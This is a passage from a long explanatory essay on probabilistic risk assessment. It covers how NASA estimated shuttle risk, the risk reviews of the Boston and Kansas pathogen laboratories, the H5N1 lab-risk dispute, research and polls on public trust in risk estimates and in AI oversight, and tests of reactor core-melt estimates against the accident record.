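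*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains how an estimate of the chance of success could come out so low. Apollo's analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for the subsystems, and combining those rates compounded the pessimism. If a mission depends on 100 subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 flights, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If the analyst instead assumes that each fails once in 50 flights, the calculated chance of success drops to 13 per cent. Apollo then lost no astronauts in space, which discredited both the estimate and the method.

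NASA turned to a qualitative approach. Engineers asked what would happen if each component failed and listed those whose failure could destroy the vehicle. By 1986 the list had 2,369 items, but it did not show which were most likely to fail. The approach also dealt poorly with combinations of failures.

### Managers, engineers and Challenger

NASA needed risk estimates for the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, because it was due to launch spacecraft that carried plutonium. In a study Jones describes, analysts found that solid-fuel rockets, the kind used as the shuttle's boosters, had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA instead "decided to assume" a failure rate of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had involved gathering data and then disregarding it, "apparently per sponsor direction". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Although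 Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA had assured the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747.

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a booster joint, after a very cold night. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose only one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

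Feynman started from the launch record of solid-fuel rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about one in 25. He thought one in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might lower the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

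Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers had apparently solved many of the problems, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is one surprise for every 500 times an engine flies. A shuttle has three engines but could survive some failures, so he concluded only that the risk from unknown engine faults was at least about one in 500 per flight. For all engine faults, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated one in 300, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000 and NASA's management one in 100,000.

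The managers also misread their own flight record. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. The record of 24 flights without a loss was also weak evidence of safety, since it showed with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of loss per flight was below about one in eight.

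Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and secure funds, or that they may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers.

### The return of PRA

The commission's recommendations led to an audit by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the committee found that NASA had based its numbers almost entirely on subjective judgement, even where test data existed. The agency's list of critical items had grown to 4,686, which made it harder to decide what to fix first.

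NASA commissioned several PRAs, though many of its staff thought them expensive and too subjective. One, in the early 1990s, examined the heat-resistant tiles under the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. It attributed about 10 per cent of the total risk to the tiles, and 85 per cent of that to 15 per cent of them, so inspectors knew where to look. It also identified a risk that involved two NASA centres, since insulation could break off the external fuel tank, which one centre managed, and hit the tiles, which the other managed.

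In February 2003 the orbiter Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulation from the tank had punctured the front edge of its left wing during launch. The tile study had identified the source of the debris but had not analysed the part that was hit. Similarly, the Reactor Safety Study had covered small leaks but not the particular accident sequence at Three Mile Island.

The table lists the main estimates, mostly as reported by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

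| Date | Basis | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Contractor's engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Another contractor, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Before 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Before 1986 | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| After Challenger | PRA of the launch for a plutonium-carrying mission | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | First attempt at a PRA of the whole flight | 1 in 131 |
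| 1998 | Unpublished, limited PRA | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Accounts of the 1995 result disagree. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a range from one in 76 to one in 230, and The New York Times (2005) lists one in 145, the figure most often quoted, among the official estimates. NASA's director of shuttle operations told the Los Angeles Times that the updated figure was one in 248, just outside the range. The range does not account for some components and external hazards, which the analysts left out to save money.

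### Why the later estimate was so much higher

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's analysts calculated how dangerous each stage of it had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the latest PRA, which drew on 30 years of flight experience, to the shuttle as it was on earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports the results, citing the newspaper Florida Today. The risk was one in 9 on each of the first nine flights, one in 10 on the next 16 and one in 90 at the end. Benjamin and colleagues give one in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved before Challenger and then fell in steps, mainly after NASA had learned from accidents what to fix.

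The shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". This claim can be tested with a recalculation by Benjamin and colleagues. They estimated the risk of the first flight as if the two accidents had never happened, replacing the probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values in recent assessments, and got about one in 42. By this measure, hindsight about the accidents raised the estimate by a factor of about 3.5, to one in 12. But even the one in 42 estimate is about 2,400 times the managers' figure, and hindsight about the accidents cannot explain that difference.

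The comparison is a little unfair to NASA, because the figure of one in 42 still relies on later knowledge of the vehicle, including for the two substituted values. But the contractor who used failure data in 1983 reached one in 35 without that knowledge. Shannon was right only about the smaller part of the gap, and NASA had some warning even about that part. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. NASA underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had survived them.

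New rockets generally fail much more often than their later records suggest. Across 19 launch systems, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 per cent over the long term. An analyst who knows the failure rates of well-understood parts still knows little about design errors that only flight will expose.

A retrospective estimate may be too high. Hamlin's figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. They also imply about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. NASA may have been lucky, but analysts who have seen an accident may also overestimate the probability of its cause.

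The shuttle also kept changing, so no single figure could be right for the whole programme. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. Later, to comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more foam came off. The change raised the total risk by about 80 per cent, beginning with a flight in December 1998, the same year as the estimate of one in 234.

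The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, a rate of about one in 68. If the risk had been constant, the 95 per cent range for it would run from about one in 19 to one in 560. Two losses are therefore too few to establish whether the engineers' one in 100 or the 1995 estimate was closer to the average risk. They do rule out the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 per flight, under which the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

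### Two laboratories

Analysts of pathogen laboratories have much less data to work with. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, agreed to help fund a biosafety level 4 laboratory at Boston University. Level 4 is the highest level of containment and covers viruses such as Ebola. The site was in a crowded part of the city, and residents sued.

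NIH's 2007 draft risk assessment compared possible outbreaks at the Boston site with those at a suburban and a rural site, and found no greater danger in the city. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review it. The reviewers called the analysis "not sound and credible" because it did not develop the worst cases properly and gave too little information to compare the sites. NIH had concentrated on diseases that do not spread easily between people, for which a crowded neighbourhood matters less.

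NIH began a new assessment, and this time a National Research Council committee commented during the work. The final assessment, in 2012, covered 13 pathogens, including the SARS virus and the 1918 influenza virus, and again found the risk to the public low at all three sites. The laboratory received its last local approval for level 4 work in December 2017.

The second dispute concerned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned as a replacement for an ageing animal-disease laboratory on an island off New York. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs. Congress ordered DHS to assess the risk and the National Research Council to review the assessment, and froze construction money until the review was complete.

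The reviewers used DHS's 2010 figures to calculate a nearly 70 per cent chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. They considered the assessment inadequate, and Congress demanded another. In 2012 DHS put the same chance at 0.11 per cent. As yearly rates, the estimates are about one in 42 and one in 45,000, so the estimated risk fell about a thousandfold in two years.

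The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the revision "a substantial improvement" and its quantitative framework an important advance, but the new reviewers did not believe the result. DHS's contractors had assumed very low rates of human error without supporting evidence, underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and mishandled the dependence between failures. Some of the fall in estimated risk may have been real, because the design had advanced since 2010, but the reviewers could not verify how much.

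They neither endorsed the 70 per cent figure nor offered one of their own. The headline of Ziegler's (2012) report for Kansas City public radio, *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess*, described the position accurately. Congress had made the funding conditional on completing a review, not on a favourable verdict, so the criticism did not block construction. The facility formally opened in May 2023.

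### Influenza and the 33-billion-year estimate

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might let the virus start a pandemic, but critics feared that the research could start one.

In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published an estimate of the risk that laboratory work on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections with dangerous pathogens in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Using models of outbreaks, they estimated that one infected worker had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting an epidemic that spread widely. Multiplying the infection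 rate by this chance gives a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that one laboratory does such work. Using a wide range of possible death rates, they calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory and concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

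| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection record | All dangerous pathogens in US laboratories, four infections | Viruses only, no infections |
| Safeguards | Those of an average level 3 laboratory | Extra credit for closed cabinets, staff working in pairs, masks and vaccination |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5 to 60 per cent | Much less likely, because of vaccination, treatment and isolation |
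| Behaviour in people | Might spread as it does in ferrets | Ferret results may not apply |

The choice of infection record makes little difference to the estimated infection rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, point out that a record with no infections supports only an upper limit on the rate. For 2,000 laboratory-years that limit is 0.15 per cent, slightly below their own estimate of 0.2 per cent. They add that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that laboratories commonly fail to report infections.

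Almost all of the difference must therefore come from the credit Fouchier gave his safeguards. He argued reasonably that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his, where staff handled the virus only inside sealed equipment. But nobody has measured how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and multiplying the reductions assumes that no single mistake can defeat several safeguards. In early 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a sample of milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where the first laboratory's cabinets could not contain it. The chance of a mistake in the analysis is also far greater than the estimated probability of one in 33 billion.

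Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates were also uncertain, especially for deaths, because a virus altered to spread more easily might become less lethal. To assess the value of ferret experiments, Buhnerkempe and Gostic compared 240 estimates of influenza transmission in ferrets and humans. Transmission between ferrets accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in human transmission between types of influenza. The ferret results are therefore hard to dismiss, but the samples were too small to classify a particular virus with confidence.

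### What the commissioned assessment settled

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and two related groups of coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. NIH then commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity oversaw and reviewed the work. The final report came out in 2016 and was more than 1,000 pages long.

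Gryphon's analysts concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so they mostly calculated relative risks, comparing a modified virus with an unmodified one under the same conditions. Many modifications added little risk, but a few could add a great deal, such as making a virus more transmissible when people had little immunity to it. These comparisons helped officials decide which experiments needed special scrutiny, but they did not settle whether Lipsitch and Inglesby or Fouchier had the better estimate of the total risk. The NRC had made a similar distinction in 1979, when it kept the Reactor Safety Study's comparisons but rejected its estimate of the overall risk.

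The advisory board recommended additional oversight for a small subset of experiments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing each proposed experiment that could create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. NIH suspended or ended dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy.

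None of these policies sets a numerical limit on risk. They define the experiments of concern by what the resulting virus might do and leave the rest to reviewers' judgment. This approach is closer to the AEC's old lists of credible accidents than to the NRC's safety goals. But a numerical limit would be little use when competent scientists' estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of millions.

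### Who paid, who checked and what happened

| Estimate | Commissioned by | Outside review | Failure data | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle before 1986 | NASA | Air Force criticised one study | Launch record, which NASA largely set aside | NASA kept flying until Challenger |
| Boston laboratory | NIH, which was funding it | National Research Council, first for the state and then for NIH | Very little | NIH redid the work and the laboratory opened |
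| Kansas laboratory | DHS, which was planning it | National Research Council, on Congress's orders | Very little on human error | DHS revised the estimate and construction went ahead |
| Influenza, 2014 and 2015 | Nobody; scientists on each side made their own | Critics' replies in the same journal | A few reported infections | The dispute continued during the funding pause |
| Influenza, 2016 | NIH, which funded the research | Federal advisory board | Too little for a total | Case-by-case review |

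As with reactors, every official estimate came from an agency with an interest in going ahead. That does not make the estimates wrong, and NASA's later PRAs gave much higher risks than its managers had. But the two most implausible figures, the managers' one in 100,000 and Fouchier's one in 33 billion years, came from people defending their own work, and no failure record supported either figure.

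Independent review improved the analysis in Boston and exposed unsupported assumptions in Kansas. It had less effect on the decisions, since both laboratories opened. The Boston reviewers had more influence because courts and state officials could delay the project until NIH produced a better assessment, whereas DHS could proceed in Kansas once the reviewers had reported.

The shuttle estimates, unlike the laboratory estimates, could also be checked against experience, because the shuttle flew often and its true risk was high. Even if the Kansas facility operates for 50 years without a release, the 95 per cent upper limit on its yearly risk will be about 6 per cent. That would not rule out DHS's 2010 estimate, let alone confirm the one that replaced it.

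## What surveys and experiments show about public trust in risk estimates

Researchers have found it useful to distinguish whether people believe a risk estimate, whether they trust the institution that produced it, and whether they accept the technology. Chauncey Starr had earlier expected people to accept nuclear power once they saw how small its calculated risk was. But a resident may believe that the local reactor is very unlikely to melt down and still want it closed. Another may be content to live beside it without ever having heard of a risk estimate.

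### What people count as risk

Starr had used existing records to infer which risks people accept, but in 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to motorcycles. Some rated the benefits to society, and others rated the risk of death by giving the safest item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and rated it on nine scales, such as how voluntary and how new it was. The study measured perceived risk and acceptance, not belief in official estimates.

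The nine scales largely reduced to two dimensions. Risks scored high on "dread" if they seemed catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening, and high on "unknown" if they were new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) compared these rankings with those of 15 professional risk assessors. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and the professionals ranked it 20th. The professionals' judgements followed yearly deaths closely and were unrelated to any of the nine scales. Yet the League members did not think reactors were killing many people. In related work by the same researchers, lay participants gave nuclear power the lowest death toll on the list for an ordinary year. For a disastrous year, about a quarter guessed 100,000 deaths or more, roughly twice the Reactor Safety Study's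 worst case of about 48,000 including later cancers. The public and the official analysts therefore had fairly similar ideas of the worst accident and differed mainly over how much weight to give it, which an average number of deaths per year cannot settle.

Slovic also argued that people read accidents as signals. A train crash that kills dozens causes little alarm beyond the victims' community because people think they understand trains. A small reactor accident can cause far more alarm because it may mean that worse is coming. Three Mile Island is his main example. This reaction is partly reasonable, since the Reactor Safety Study had implied only a one in 50 chance of a core melt by the time of that accident, and a single accident is a large part of the evidence about something so rare.

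In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 American adults recruited online in August 2013. The two rankings of risk were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Nuclear power now came second, after handguns. Of all 30 items, participants rated it the least voluntary, least controllable, newest, most dreaded and most likely to be fatal if something went wrong. Yet they thought scientists understood its risks about as well as those of the other items. A more thorough risk assessment would do little to reassure people who already believe that the experts know the risk.

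Another of the 1978 findings did not replicate. In the original study, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns as the greatest risk but were content with the current level of risk, while they wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer. They also wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer, which is hard to believe. With only 33 and 42 people in the groups, a few extreme answers could have distorted these figures. Still, the result suggests that a high score for perceived risk is not necessarily a demand for regulation.

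People's feelings about a technology can also carry over from their judgement of its risks to their judgement of its benefits. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated an experiment in which people read that a technology was more or less risky and then judged its benefits. In two studies covering three technologies, people who read that the risk was high also thought the benefits were smaller, although the text didn't mention benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link, but they compared risk ratings from one group with benefit ratings from another. The repeated experiment is better evidence of how the two judgements are related within one person, and it suggests that a reassuring risk figure might make a technology seem more useful as well as safer.

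### How trust is lost

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that disputes over risk come less from public ignorance than from distrust, and that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news reports about a nuclear plant in their community and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news changed their trust much more than good news did. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

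Slovic's students were predicting their own reactions, and he had no way to make the good and bad news equally strong. People already expect a nuclear plant to go a year without an accident, so they learn less from that than from a cover-up. Mathew White and Richard Eiser later found that the asymmetry was much stronger for specific events than for general company policies.

People's existing opinions also affect how they respond to news about a risk. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less after both good and bad news than people who already trusted it. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also thought the bad news was more informative than the good. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior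 Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that supporters and opponents mostly interpreted events to fit their existing views. Since most of the British public leaned against such food, this alone could make bad news appear to have more effect on average. But bad news also had more effect on people with intermediate views, so prior attitudes do not fully explain the difference.

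In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read about an honest seller of fried dough who changed his oil daily, a restaurant manager who broke the rules by reusing old oil, or nothing. The bad news lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good news raised it by 0.23. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary.) The difference was statistically significant, but only just. The experiment supports the basic claim that bad news has more effect than good news. However, it measured trust in people generally, so it provides little evidence about trust in regulators, who usually have a long record by which people can judge them.

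An agency with a poor reputation will therefore probably gain little from publishing a favourable estimate, because the people it most wants to persuade will discount it. The results also suggest what might help. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents considered it particularly important that regulators label modified food, provide a test to detect it, consult the public and make companies liable for any damage. Most of these measures, like Slovic's local board, give people some protection if the experts turn out to be wrong.

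### Comparisons with everyday risks

The Executive Summary of 1975 compared reactors with cars, lightning and meteorites. Official advice on such comparisons has often relied on experts' own sense of what people will accept. A 1988 manual for the American chemical industry, co-written by Slovic, ranked 14 comparisons that a plant manager might use, from most to least acceptable. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1990) asked people from varied backgrounds to rate the acceptability of the same statements and found no correlation between these ratings and the manual's predictions. The experiment did not measure whether the statements changed people's estimates of the risk, but its result is a good reason to test a comparison on its audience before publishing it.

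Comparisons can nevertheless change how large a risk seems. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Ann Miller (1994) asked homeowners in New Jersey to imagine that their houses contained a certain level of radon or asbestos. Each read a brochure with a "risk ladder", a chart of exposure levels with the most dangerous at the top. The same level of risk seemed more threatening three-quarters of the way up the ladder than a quarter of the way up, although its position depended only on where the designer chose to begin and end the chart. The graphs in the Executive Summary placed reactors far below other causes of mass death, and that position might well have reassured readers whether or not the calculation was sound.

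The psychological surveys suggest that this reassurance would fail where people care about control and consent as well as the chance of death. A driver has some control over the risk of a crash and accepts it for an obvious benefit, while someone who lives near a reactor has little control over the risk of an accident and may never have agreed to it. The Executive Summary treated deaths from the two causes as equivalent, so its comparison did not address much of what people disliked about nuclear power.

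### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials have often feared. They ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, using subjects such as unemployment, migration and climate change. Some people read a plain figure, others read it with a numerical range, and others with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but the range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all. Verbal warnings reduced trust more. Most of the figures were routine statistics with fairly narrow ranges, so an agency might lose more trust if it admitted that its estimate of a catastrophic risk could be wrong by a factor of 100.

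Branden Johnson and Slovic (1995) ran three experiments in Eugene, Oregon, each with between 180 and 272 people, who read invented news stories about an environmental health risk. Some readers took a range of risk estimates as a sign that the agency was honest, and some took it as a sign of incompetence. Readers also found an estimate of one in a million less credible than one of one in 1,000. Their doubt was sensible, because a flaw in the analysis can easily outweigh a very small probability, but it suggests that a smaller estimate may not be more reassuring.

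John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared complete messages and measured trust separately from acceptance. In one experiment, British participants read either a persuasive message in favour of nuclear power or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Participants considered the balanced message more trustworthy, especially if they had started with neutral or negative views of nuclear power. But those who read the persuasive message were more likely to vote for nuclear power afterwards. An agency that wants support for a project may therefore have a short-term reason to write a persuasive message, even if readers trust it less.

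This plausibly explains the appeal of the 1975 summary, although participants in the experiment read a message only once and never learned whether it was misleading. The NRC's readers learned in January 1979 that the agency no longer stood by the summary. If trust in regulators is also easier to lose than to gain, the withdrawal would have lost the NRC more trust than the original reassurance had gained. The experiments on uncertainty suggest that the study could have given a much wider range from the beginning with little loss of trust.

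### Nuclear power in the polls

CBS News and The New York Times asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants. The question measures only acceptance of new reactors.

| Poll | Recent accident | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | none | 69% |
| April 1979 | Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986 | Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | none | 57% |
| March 2011 | Fukushima | 43% |

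Support fell after each accident and had partly recovered by 2008. Gallup, however, found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity both in early March 2011, days before the Fukushima accident, and a year later. Gallup's question did not mention new plants, and any immediate shock could have faded within the year. Support in Gallup's polls then dropped to a low of 44 per cent in 2016, although there had been no new accident. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less worried about energy supplies.

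Support for nuclear energy fell more in Japan. In a survey by the polling network WIN-Gallup International in the weeks after the accident, 39 per cent of Japanese respondents favoured nuclear energy, while 62 per cent remembered favouring it beforehand. People may misremember their past opinions, so the true fall may have been different. Polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023, when 51 per cent supported it.

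Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and questioned the same people again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in those responsible for it had both fallen. But people who had been more trusting before the accident were still more trusting afterwards, which is consistent with the experiments on existing opinions.

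By 2025 American support for nuclear energy was near its highest recorded level. Gallup found 61 per cent in favour. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults that spring, 59 per cent wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020. Support had grown among both Republicans and Democrats. The calculated risk of a typical American reactor did not change enough in those five years to explain the increase. Concern about electricity supply and climate change is a more likely cause.

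Polls cannot isolate the effect of a risk study on these opinions. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. All three events fell between the polls of July 1977 and April 1979. Even a poll in February 1979 would have had to identify who had heard about the withdrawal, and those people were probably already unusually interested in nuclear power. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to show the news of the withdrawal to a random half of a sample before any accident occurred.

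### Whom people trust on AI

Surveys on artificial intelligence have mostly asked about institutions, and the public doubts the two that currently do most to judge the risk, companies and government. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and reported in April 2025 that 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, while 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Of the 1,013 AI experts Pew also questioned, 55 per cent doubted the companies and 53 per cent the government. Because the experts largely share the public's distrust, lack of technical knowledge cannot be its only cause.

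Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, and 72 per cent thought that independent experts should test AI systems for safety. Fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it. This preference does not establish that people would believe the experts' results. People may also stop seeing experts as independent if a company pays them and supplies their data.

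Trust also varies by country. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A risk assessment endorsed by the American government could therefore be received very differently abroad, even if all its readers understood the analysis.

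### Error or good judgement?

Some public distrust is plainly mistaken. People who think less of a technology's benefits only because they have read about its risks are confusing two questions, and a hazard's position on a chart should not affect how dangerous it seems. Recent news may also distort judgement. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that reports of a plane crash and a mass shooting in July 2013 made their participants more inclined to see aviation and handguns as catastrophic risks. Such mistakes can lead to deaths, since a country that gives up nuclear power out of exaggerated fear may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution every year. On this view, the remedy is to give the public clearer numbers and better-tested explanations.

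It is reasonable to give less weight to a risk estimate from someone who stands to gain from it, as the AEC and NASA's managers stood to gain from theirs, even though this may lead people to reject a sound analysis. People who cannot check the mathematics can still ask who commissioned the estimate and what happened to earlier estimates from the same source.

Other objections concern values. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that a single risk value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare enormous ones, and that analysts make political choices when they decide which harms to count. For example, an assessment of a chemical store may cover the explosion hazard but ignore the threat to groundwater and long-term exposure. They also warn that calling a danger a "risk" can lead to years of analysis while the danger remains. The three, all engineers,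 still consider probability essential for comparing possible failures. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't settle how an assessor should weigh dread or lack of consent against the number of deaths. F. R. Farmer chose, on the public's behalf, to give extra weight to large accidents in his limit line.

The two explanations call for different responses, and the same person may need both. Someone who fears that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb is mistaken, and an engineer can explain why. If the same person objects that the neighbours bear the risk while the owner's liability is limited, a lower core damage frequency does not address that objection.

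## Tests of the estimates against accidents and against each other

Someone who cannot follow a fault tree can still count accidents. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At the Reactor Safety Study's core melt frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the average number of core melts over that time would be 0.75. There were at least three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is:

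1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) ≈ 0.04

A 4 per cent chance casts doubt on the estimate but does not rule it out. Reactors have since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which raises the chance to 8 per cent. The result also depends heavily on what the analyst decides to count.

### What to count

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no full record of core damage, so researchers compile their own lists. In 2011 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, listed 11 reactors with core damage, including early experimental ones. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) left out experimental plants and minor damage and counted eight. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2011) counted only the four reactors, one at Chernobyl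 and three at Fukushima, in accidents rated level 7, the highest on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

The table adds three counts based on Raju's list and total of 15,247 reactor-years. Two of them cover only light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and include all large American plants. Both are based on the assumption that light-water reactors account for about three-quarters of those reactor-years.

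| Count | Number | Reactor-years for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran: reactors with core melts, some experimental | 11 | 1,300 |
| Raju: commercial reactors with serious core damage | 8 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,500 |
| Light-water reactors only | 5 | 2,300 |
| Light-water reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 3,800 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues: reactors in level 7 accidents | 4 | 3,600 |
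| Level 7 accidents, with Fukushima as one | 2 | 7,600 |

The highest rate is nearly six times the lowest. Raju argues that it is incorrect to count Fukushima once, because each reactor there contributed its own years to the total. He is right for estimating how many reactors melt down per reactor-year. But one tsunami disabled all three, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often accidents begin. Lelieveld, Lawrence and Kunkel (2013) replied to critics that the reactors could be treated as independent because their safety provisions "must be independent", but this is a design requirement that the Fukushima reactors did not meet.

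Leaving out foreign designs is also reasonable up to a point, since an American plant cannot fail in quite the way Chernobyl did. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes this as a common response from countries where the accident did not happen, and it is one of the explanations John Downer warned about.

### Why a fleet's record cannot settle one plant's estimate

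The Reactor Safety Study's figure came from two American reactors, while the record covers hundreds of reactors of many designs. If nine-tenths of the world's reactors had a core damage frequency of one in 20,000 per year and the rest had a frequency of one in 1,000, the fleet would average 2.2 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents would then be no surprise, even though the lower estimate was right for most plants.

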